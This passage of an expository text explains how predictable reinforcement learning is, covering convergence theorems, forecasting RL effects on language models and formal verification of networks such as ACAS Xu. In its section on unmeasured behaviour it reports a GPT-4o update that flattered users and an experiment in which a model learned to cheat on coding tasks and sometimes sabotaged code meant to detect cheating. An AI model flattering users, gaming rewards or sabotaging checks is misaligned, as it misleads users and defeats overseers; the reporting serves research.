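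Fazel and colleagues also proved a version for learners that do not know the system. Such a learner tries slightly altered copies of its policy, measures their costs in simulation, and estimates the slope from the differences. If the starting states are bounded and the learner runs enough simulations, it gets as close to the optimal cost as desired with high probability. The number of simulations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

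For the trolley, then, a learned policy is just as predictable as a designed one. If training ends with $k$ within 0.01 of 0.618, the loop is stable for every $b$ up to at least 3.18. Anyone can calculate this bound before training, and the seed affects only the values $k$ passes through during training.

*Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2020) extended these results by proving convergence for tasks with a fixed end time and random disturbances, and applied the method to selling a large holding of an asset. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) extended them to learners that receive a bonus for keeping their actions random, in systems where the noise scales with the state or action.

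An LQG policy needs internal variables to keep track of past measurements. Zheng and Tang (2026) settled an open question in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* by proving that if the policy has as many internal variables as the system has state variables, every local minimum of the cost is a global one. The cost is also flat at some worse policies, so a learner might slow down or stop there, but Zheng and Tang show how to add an internal variable that almost always creates a direction in which the cost falls. With fewer internal variables than state variables, a learner can get stuck at a worse policy.

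A learner that reaches the global minimum has found the controller whose margins Doyle studied. One could therefore predict its policy exactly, but a 0.07% error in the strength of its actions might still make it unstable. Fazel and colleagues list robustness without a model as an open problem.

### When Q-learning with a table must find the optimal policy

Q-learning has a convergence theorem too, which Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992. If the learner uses a table, the entries converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 under these conditions:

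- The numbers of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The fraction $\eta$ by which each update moves an entry shrinks at a suitable rate. Its sum over all updates of an entry must be infinite, so that the learner can correct any starting value, and the sum of its squares must be finite, so that random variation averages out. Using $1/n$ for an entry's $n$th update satisfies both.

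The theorem holds because the discount factor shrinks errors. Suppose no entry is wrong by more than 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an update's target includes only nine tenths of any error in the next state's entries, so on average the target is wrong by at most 9. As the learner updates all its entries, the largest possible error keeps shrinking.

In an environment without randomness, a learner with $\eta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its largest error by at least 10% each time it updates the whole table. If the best action in every state is worth at least 0.1 more than the next best, the learner chooses the best action in every state once all errors are below 0.05. Starting from errors of up to 10, this takes at most 51 updates of the whole table. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can take 528.

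If there is only one optimal policy, every run that meets the conditions eventually learns it. If several policies are equally good, the Q-values are still predictable, but which of those policies the agent learns is not.

### Which conditions deep reinforcement learning breaks

Deep reinforcement learning usually breaks several conditions of both theorems:

| Condition | Theorem | Typical deep reinforcement learning |
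|---|---|---|
| Linear system, quadratic cost | Policy gradient | Feet hit the ground, objects slip, and rewards take almost any form |
| Linear policy | Policy gradient | A neural network |
| Starting policy that controls the system | Policy gradient | Random initial weights, with which a walking robot falls over |
| Separate entry for each state and action | Q-learning | Shared weights, so one update changes many estimates |
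| Every action tried infinitely often in every state | Q-learning | Most states never visited |
| Suitably shrinking update size | Q-learning | Often a fixed learning rate, or a schedule found by trial |

Earlier examples show what can happen when a condition fails. The two-arm learner that never returned to the better arm did not keep trying every action. The one-weight network could settle on the worse action even with regular exploration, because it could not store two separate values.

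The proofs for policy gradient require a slope that exists and changes smoothly. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers had proved this condition holds in environments with finitely many states, and nearly holds for the linear-quadratic problem wherever the cost is finite. The condition can fail in chaotic environments, and restricting the policy to linear rules does not prevent this, since their logistic map example had only one adjustable number.

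When a training run breaks a condition of the policy gradient theorem, the theorem no longer applies, but the run may still go well. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO scored consistently on the hopper, even though the hopper breaks almost all of the theorem's conditions. The researchers learned how consistent the scores were by training the agents.

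## How far can the effect of reinforcement learning on a language model be predicted?

Most of the conditions that made the trolley's controller predictable don't hold for reinforcement learning on a language model. But a language model has an advantage over a robot trained from random weights, because it has already learned from a large body of text. Before reinforcement learning starts, anyone can sample answers from this base model and count how often it does something. Many training recipes also penalize the model for moving away from the base model, and the best possible policy under such a penalty has an exact formula.

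### A formula for the best policy

Treat a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action, and let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be its probability under the base model. Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. The optimal policy is

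$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The policy affects only the divergence, which is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The 4 by 4 grid had 512 optimal policies, but with the penalty there is exactly one. Under that policy, the ratio of the probabilities of two answers with the same reward is the same as under the base model.

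Suppose the reward is 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for all others, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A behaviour that the base model shows 1% of the time rises to 99.6% in the optimal policy, but one that it shows 0.0001% of the time rises to only 2.2%. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the rarer behaviour rises to 99.8%, so a modest change in one setting can determine whether the optimal policy shows a behaviour almost never or almost always.

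A designer who can compute the reward can sample from the optimal policy without training. The designer draws answers from the base model, keeps every rewarded one, and keeps each of the others with a probability of 1 in 22,000. The remaining answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly. This takes about 100 draws per answer for the 1% behaviour and about 21,500 for the rare behaviour, which is too slow for a chatbot but fast enough for checking what a reward favours.

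The formula describes where training would end if it converged fully. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found that training stops short of that point. They trained a small language model with different values of $\beta$ and measured how much its behaviour changed after an edit to the reward. The change levelled off at about half of what the formula implies. After one kind of edit, the model behaved as if $\beta$ were about 0.0065 larger than its actual value, and in a later test about 0.003 larger. These differences are large, since their standard setting for $\beta$ was 0.005.

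With $\beta$ that small, the formula is also uninformative about rare behaviour. A reward difference of 1 between two answers multiplies their odds by $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits, so the formula predicts near certainty for almost any rewarded behaviour, however rare. Some large training runs have no penalty at all, and then all policies that give only rewarded answers are again tied as optimal.

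### Training can only reward what the model tries

Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm that Mendi and Bent used, learns nothing from a group in which no answer earns a reward. With eight answers per group, a behaviour with a probability of 1% appears at least once in $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%, of groups, and one with a probability of 0.0001% appears in about one group in 125,000. The 2.2% in the formula is therefore optimistic for most runs, which will end before the behaviour appears once.

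Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the starting probability of a behavior to test how much it matters. The task was to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They made the quotation more likely in one copy of each model by fine-tuning it on data in which a fifth of the examples were the quotation. They trained another copy against the quotation until it had practically disappeared. Then they applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the exact quotation and reducing the reward if the model added other text. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after.

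| Model | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Raised, before | Raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All the copies trained against the quotation stayed at 0.00%. Each figure comes from 10,000 samples, so 0.00% means rarer than roughly one in 3,000, but not necessarily impossible. The unaltered Qwen2-7B did not visibly improve for about 40 steps, then improved quickly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, although their table shows a rise to 10.0%. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. Size was a poor predictor of learning here, since the largest model learned nothing.

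They then gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to match it. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, while Qwen3-8B remained at 0.

Partial credit made a larger difference on a competition math problem about how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 117, in 3.92% of samples. Training with a reward for the correct answer alone raised this to 10.2%. When a second language model graded five intermediate steps and gave credit for each, the rate rose to 92.2%. A copy that had started near 0% never gave the right answer, but its average reward still climbed to about 0.6, which was the reward for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for answering 118.

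With the same kind of all-or-nothing reward, a starting probability just under 4% led to 99.9% on the quotation and 10.2% on the maths problem. The starting probability matters a great deal, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome. The maths result also covers only one problem, and the researchers already knew its solution and could specify the steps.

### Counting successes before the run

A better forecast also accounts for the length of the run. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest on four tries in five. In a few puzzles the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. If this happens in 5% of puzzles, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

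The researchers controlled how often the training games showed the switch, and then applied reinforcement learning. When the switch was fairly common, the models moved towards the best policy. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of choosing the hammer after two failures of the key from 56% to 77%, and lowered it after one failure from 22% to 10%. When the switch was rare, each run nearly always learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some but not all.

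To predict which runs would succeed, they calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt takes the new action and wins. If $q_i$ is the probability that a single attempt at problem $i$ does so under the base model, and each group has $N$ attempts, the number is

$$\sum_i \big[1 - (1 - q_i)^N\big].$$

One in ten runs learned the switch when this number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. The relationship held across 400 runs. It also explained why groups of 256 did worse than groups of 4 with the same total number of attempts. A second success in a group adds little, so extra successes in large groups are mostly wasted. In one test, the switch was so rare that no run had learned it. The researchers then gave 20 new runs four or eight times the budget. Based on this number, 15.1 of them were expected to learn the switch, and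 15 did.

If the figure of 35 applied to the earlier example with groups of eight, the 1% behaviour would need about 450 groups for an even chance, and the 0.0001% behaviour about 4.4 million. But Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, and their largest model had only 85 million weights. Relying on the threshold for a large model would require measuring it again.

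The count also gives only a probability, so two runs with the same settings can end differently, much as two of Mendi and Bent's runs on Qwen3-8B did. It also doesn't show where a learned behaviour will spread. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a certain obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general rule from other obstacles.

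In a simpler task, even a side effect of reinforcement learning can be calculated mathematically. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the parity of 50 bits. Some training examples gave only the result, and others worked through the bits one at a time. The models quickly learned the long method but could only guess when they answered briefly. When a quarter of the examples were long, a model gave a long answer a quarter of the time and was right in 62.5% of all cases.

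Suppose each round of training keeps only the correct answers and teaches the model to imitate them. All of the long answers survive but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then to 4:3. Even if only one answer in 100 were long at the start, long answers would be in the majority after seven rounds. In the experiments, the models soon reached 100% accuracy and wrote much longer answers, although length was not part of the reward.

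### Does the training add abilities or select among them?

If reinforcement learning only made existing behaviours more common, a designer could find every behaviour the trained model might learn by reading a large sample of the base model's answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods work roughly this way. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

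Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest questions it could still solve in a set of school maths questions. The model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that training on a stronger model's answers can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

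Other researchers have since changed the training method and got different results:

- Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added a bonus for answers whose internal representations differ from the rest of the group. This removed the loss at high numbers of attempts.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher gives guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. It raised scores for both 1 and 256 attempts.
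- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to an unfinished base model improved scores for both 1 and 32 attempts, while the same training after a stage of fine-tuning only sharpened what was there.

These results limit the claim of Yue and colleagues to the recipes they tested, and they state the claim with that limit themselves. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution, so saying that the base model can already solve a problem has to mean that it can do so within a realistic number of attempts. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes making a behaviour reliably reachable from improving behaviour that the model already reaches.

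Sampling the base model helps predict the effect of reinforcement learning when the reward is all-or-nothing and the model gets no outside help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. It suggests using pass@k, which takes little compute to measure, to test whether training is worthwhile. Samples are a less complete guide when training uses partial credit, teachers or exploration bonuses.

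### Random rewards can improve a model

If the reward is random and unrelated to the answer, every answer has the same average reward. The formula then gives $\pi^* = \pi_0$, so training should change nothing. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy improved. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, it rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

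This did not work for every model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on each update like the one in PPO. The usual limit of 20% restricts how fast a rare token can become more common. For a token with a probability of 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Random increases and decreases then don't cancel out, and common habits grow stronger. One such habit in Qwen is reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to help with maths.

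Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation. It adds that a mismatch in question format probably makes the base model's starting score misleadingly low, so part of the gain may come from the model getting used to the format.

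Finally, the gains may depend on how strong the model already is. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the research behind this view found that clipping had too little effect to matter and reported gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies random rewards, reports that its training data do not overlap with Qwen's. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

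Clay and colleagues found that the choice of prompts matters too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with random rewards on a narrow set of maths prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, it gained little on one maths test and lost accuracy on another. A version of OLMo 3 trained on 100 maths prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on school maths questions, but its score for general knowledge hardly changed. When it was trained on 10,000 varied prompts instead, all its scores collapsed after about 400 steps. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens. The result still depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem accompanied those tokens.

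The same uninformative reward can raise a language model's score, lower it or destroy the model's abilities, so predicting the result requires knowing the base model, the prompts and the details of the algorithm.

### What a scaling curve predicts

Companies that spend a lot on a training run want to know whether more computing power will keep improving the score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of GPU time to find a curve that could tell them. If $C$ is the amount of computation and $R_0$ is the score at the start, the score is

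$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation that produces half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose $R_0$ is 0.20, $A$ is 0.61, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours. The score is then 0.41 after 2,000 hours, 0.53 after 8,000, 0.56 after 16,000 and only 0.60 after 100,000.

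In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated it to 100,000. The actual scores closely followed the extrapolation. They also repeated a smaller run three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02. This estimate was far steadier than the HalfCheetah scores of Henderson and colleagues, which could vary enough by chance to make one algorithm look like two different ones.

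These forecasts start from a run that is already well under way. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the fit less stable. It also applies to only one training recipe. Computing the model's last layer with more precise arithmetic raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some recipes became unstable when trained for longer.

More recent work suggests that this success does not extend to every task or recipe. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolating to twice the computation was highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well various methods could continue the logs of many different training runs. On the benchmark's scale, where higher is better, the best language model scored 0.43 on reward curves from reinforcement learning, and the best curve-fitting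 method scored 0.13. Models trained for this purpose did worse than repeating the last known value. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

Even a perfect curve would predict only an average score. Khatri and colleagues measured the share of correct answers to 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Two policies with the same score can reason in different ways, cheat at different rates, or behave differently outside mathematics. Khatri and colleagues saw a mild case of this in runs with small batches, where the score on the held-out problems kept rising while results on other maths tests stopped improving.

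### Forecasting how behaviour responds to a new reward

Wang and colleagues tried to predict behaviour directly. Many language models learn from a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human reader. Reward models tend to give high scores to long answers full of headings and lists, so developers edit the reward model and then retrain the policy to see whether the edit worked.

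The forecast needs only a sample of answers from the current policy, scored by both the old and the new reward model. Let $f$ be a feature of an answer, such as its number of list items, and let $\Delta r$ be the new score minus the old one. Early in training, the average of $f$ should change by

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\text{Cov}(f, \Delta r),$$

where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt and $\kappa$ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. If answers with many list items gain more from the edit than answers with few, lists become more common.

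Suppose four answers to a prompt have 0, 4, 8 and 12 list items, and an edit to the reward lowers their scores by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance between the number of list items and the change in score is −0.5, so list items should become rarer. If the same answers have 300, 200, 500 and 400 words, the covariance between length and the change in score is −7.5, so the model should also write shorter answers, even though the edit didn't change the reward for length.

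To test the method, Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to make eight versions that valued headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources either more or less than the original did. They trained six starting policies with each version and with the original, which made 54 runs, and fixed every forecast before the first run. They excluded two of the eight edits because the answers became too long, applying a rule they had also set beforehand. For the other six, the forecast gave a consistent direction for 20 of 24 changes in behaviour, and all 20 were right after about 200 steps.

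The directions of the changes were easier to predict than their sizes. A simpler method, which multiplies how much each feature's value changed by how the features vary together, also got all 20 directions right, but it explained only 50% of the variation in size, while the covariance explained 82%. One reason for the gap is that the effects of different features on a reward model's score are not additive. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

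The researchers fitted the values of $\kappa$ after the runs, so the 82% measures how well the forecasts matched the pattern of changes. They held $\kappa$ fixed in a stricter test on three real upgrades of a reward model, where the method explained 66%.

*PoEM* (2026) aims to predict the whole policy from other policies already trained from the same base model. If a new reward is the average of two old ones, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the new policy's probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies trained on the old rewards. For example, if one old policy prefers answer X to answer Y by 9 to 1 and the other is indifferent, the new policy should prefer X by 3 to 1. *PoEM* reports that similar combinations often work approximately even when the new reward isn't a simple mixture of the old ones. The exact result assumes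 that each policy has reached its optimum, which the policies of Wang and colleagues had not.

### Behaviour that nobody measured

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. The results of the usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

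The covariance method might have caught this problem, but only if someone had thought to check for flattery. Flattery is common enough to appear in a sample of answers, and a grader could have checked whether the new reward favoured it.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and sometimes tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, although no reward had encouraged this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A forecast based only on the reward would have missed this difference, because the reward was the same in both cases.

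Forecasting overall quality avoids the need to list features. Wang and colleagues forecast what they call rent, the amount by which the reward model scores an answer more highly than stronger judges do. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits by their effect on rent almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for the artificial edits but not for the real upgrades. For edits that made the reward model value a feature less, the researchers repeated the calculation partway through training and found that the incentive could grow or change sign. Repeating the forecast during a run may therefore be more useful than making one long forecast at the start, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

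Forecasts like these already help developers choose between options they have thought of. Scoring a few thousand answers takes far less compute than a training run, which Wang and colleagues put at hundreds of GPU-hours. A count of expected successes can show that a budget is too small or that a task needs partial credit. Critics object that the most damaging behaviour may be rare, unlisted or absent from the base model, and the evidence so far supports them. As a small example, Wang and colleagues excluded two edits, and with one of them 48% of answers reached the length limit. The method's good record therefore leaves out the runs that went most obviously wrong.

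Rare behaviour is especially hard to forecast because a sample may not contain it. For each starting policy, Wang and colleagues based their forecasts on 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, or 3,200 answers. If a policy does something once in 10,000 answers, there is a 73% chance that none of the 3,200 contains it, in which case its estimated covariance with any reward is zero. Training for 200 steps with 512 answers per step produces 102,400 answers, so the behaviour would appear about ten times, and the algorithm could reinforce it whenever it scored well.

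## What can be proved about a single decision of a trained policy?

A sample of a policy's outputs can easily miss one that occurs once in 10,000 decisions. After training, anyone who has the weights can instead try to prove that a forbidden output never occurs, even for an infinite set of inputs. A program that attempts this is called a verifier. The simplest proofs cover one decision and ignore what happens afterwards.

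### Inputs, outputs and a forbidden set

A verification problem has three parts: a trained network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs, and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

$$\text{there is an } x \in X \text{ with } f(x) \in Y.$$

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The policy network gives scores $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the actions forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Suppose there is an obstacle directly ahead. The sensor is slightly noisy, so $X$ contains every set of readings within a fixed distance of the true ones. $Y$ contains every output in which forward has the highest score. If no input in $X$ leads to an output in $Y$, the robot will not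 drive forward in this situation as long as the noise stays within that fixed distance.

Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{y_0}$, $e^{y_1}$ and $e^{y_2}$. Such a policy always has some chance of going forward, but a verifier can prove that the chance is small. If left scores at least 4.6 more than forward for every input in $X$, the probability of going forward is always below 1%.

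A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question.

### Searching for a counterexample, or bounding every output

One approach is to express the problem as equations and inequalities and have a solver look for an input in $X$ that the network maps to an output in $Y$. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by feeding it to the network. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish verification from falsification, which only tries to find counterexamples and proves nothing when it fails.

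The other approach, bound propagation, starts from the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer. At each layer it computes a set that contains every value the layer could produce, and usually some values it could not. There are three possible results:

- If the final set has no overlap with $Y$, the policy is safe on all of $X$.
- If the final set lies wholly inside $Y$, every input in $X$ gives a forbidden output.
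- If the final set overlaps $Y$ only partly, the question remains open, because the forbidden values may be ones the network cannot produce.

A very small network shows how this works. It uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common in neural networks. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

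with both inputs between 0 and 1. The claim is that $y$ is at most 1.5.

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and $y$ must lie between 0 and 2. This range includes values above 1.5, so the bounds don't prove the claim. They are too loose because the calculation allows both ReLUs to give 1 at the same time, although at least one of them is always 0.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU gives 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first ReLU gives 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all inputs, so the claim is true. Splitting a problem and bounding each part is called branch and bound.

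A verifier can also split the range of an input. When $x_1$ is between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU gives at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1.5. The same bound holds when $x_1$ is between 0.5 and 1, so two pieces are just enough to prove the claim.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. With $z = x_1 - x_2$, this gives

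$$y \le \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1.$$

Because the bounds are formulas in the inputs rather than fixed numbers, they preserve the connection between the ReLUs, and the two $z$ terms cancel. Many leading verifiers combine linear bounds like these with splitting.

The inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ give $y = 1$, so no method could prove that $y$ is at most 0.9. A solver would return these inputs as a counterexample.

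### Why verification is NP-hard

Once we know which ReLUs pass on their input and which output 0, a ReLU network is linear, and linear programming can quickly check it for violations. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Good bounds rule out most combinations in many networks, but for some networks, every known method needs a very long search.

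Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued this by turning a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes $1 - C$. If $s$ is the sum of a clause's three terms, then

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

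is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and $Y$ contains the outputs where the total equals the number of clauses. An input that reaches $Y$ is then a solution to the formula.

The network also has to exclude inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the expression $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. A second output can add up this expression for all the inputs, and $Y$ can require the sum to be 0. (The corresponding check printed in *Reluplex* also accepts values in the middle, but this replacement repairs the proof.)

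A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe this is impossible. Verification is itself in NP, since a counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a short way to confirm, for every network, that no counterexample exists. NP is contained in PSPACE, so predicting the result of policy iteration is at least as hard in the worst case as checking one decision of a finished ReLU network.

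### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed its advice from a model of aircraft encounters and originally stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. This training was not reinforcement learning, but the same verification methods apply because they need only the finished network.

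Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the position, heading and speed of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that such tests cannot rule out errors between the tested points.

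The tool Reluplex extends the simplex method to networks with ReLUs. It starts with values that may violate the network's constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs to that ReLU. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others.

Katz and colleagues proved two properties for 42 networks each. Together, these properties state that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations when another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving one took 7.8 hours and the other 3.5. A third property, about distant, slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and their solver, Reluplex, ran out of time on the remaining four. While checking another property, Reluplex found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and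 they said that retraining would address this.

Thirty-five networks violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. A verifier can only check the property that someone has written down, which may not be what they wanted.

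The size of $X$ also affects how long verification takes. In a test of whether small changes to one input could change the advice, Reluplex took 6 seconds when each number in the input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

The same networks are now much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but splitting clearly matters too, because a deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139.

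### What current verifiers can handle

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP 2026, up from eight in the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on GPUs. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Marabou, a solver that grew out of Reluplex, did not enter. Marzari and colleagues list it as sound and complete for fully connected and convolutional networks.

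The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five groups of problems. Time limits differed between groups.

| Network's task | Weights | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generating a road image and estimating a distance from it | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
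| Classifying small images (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

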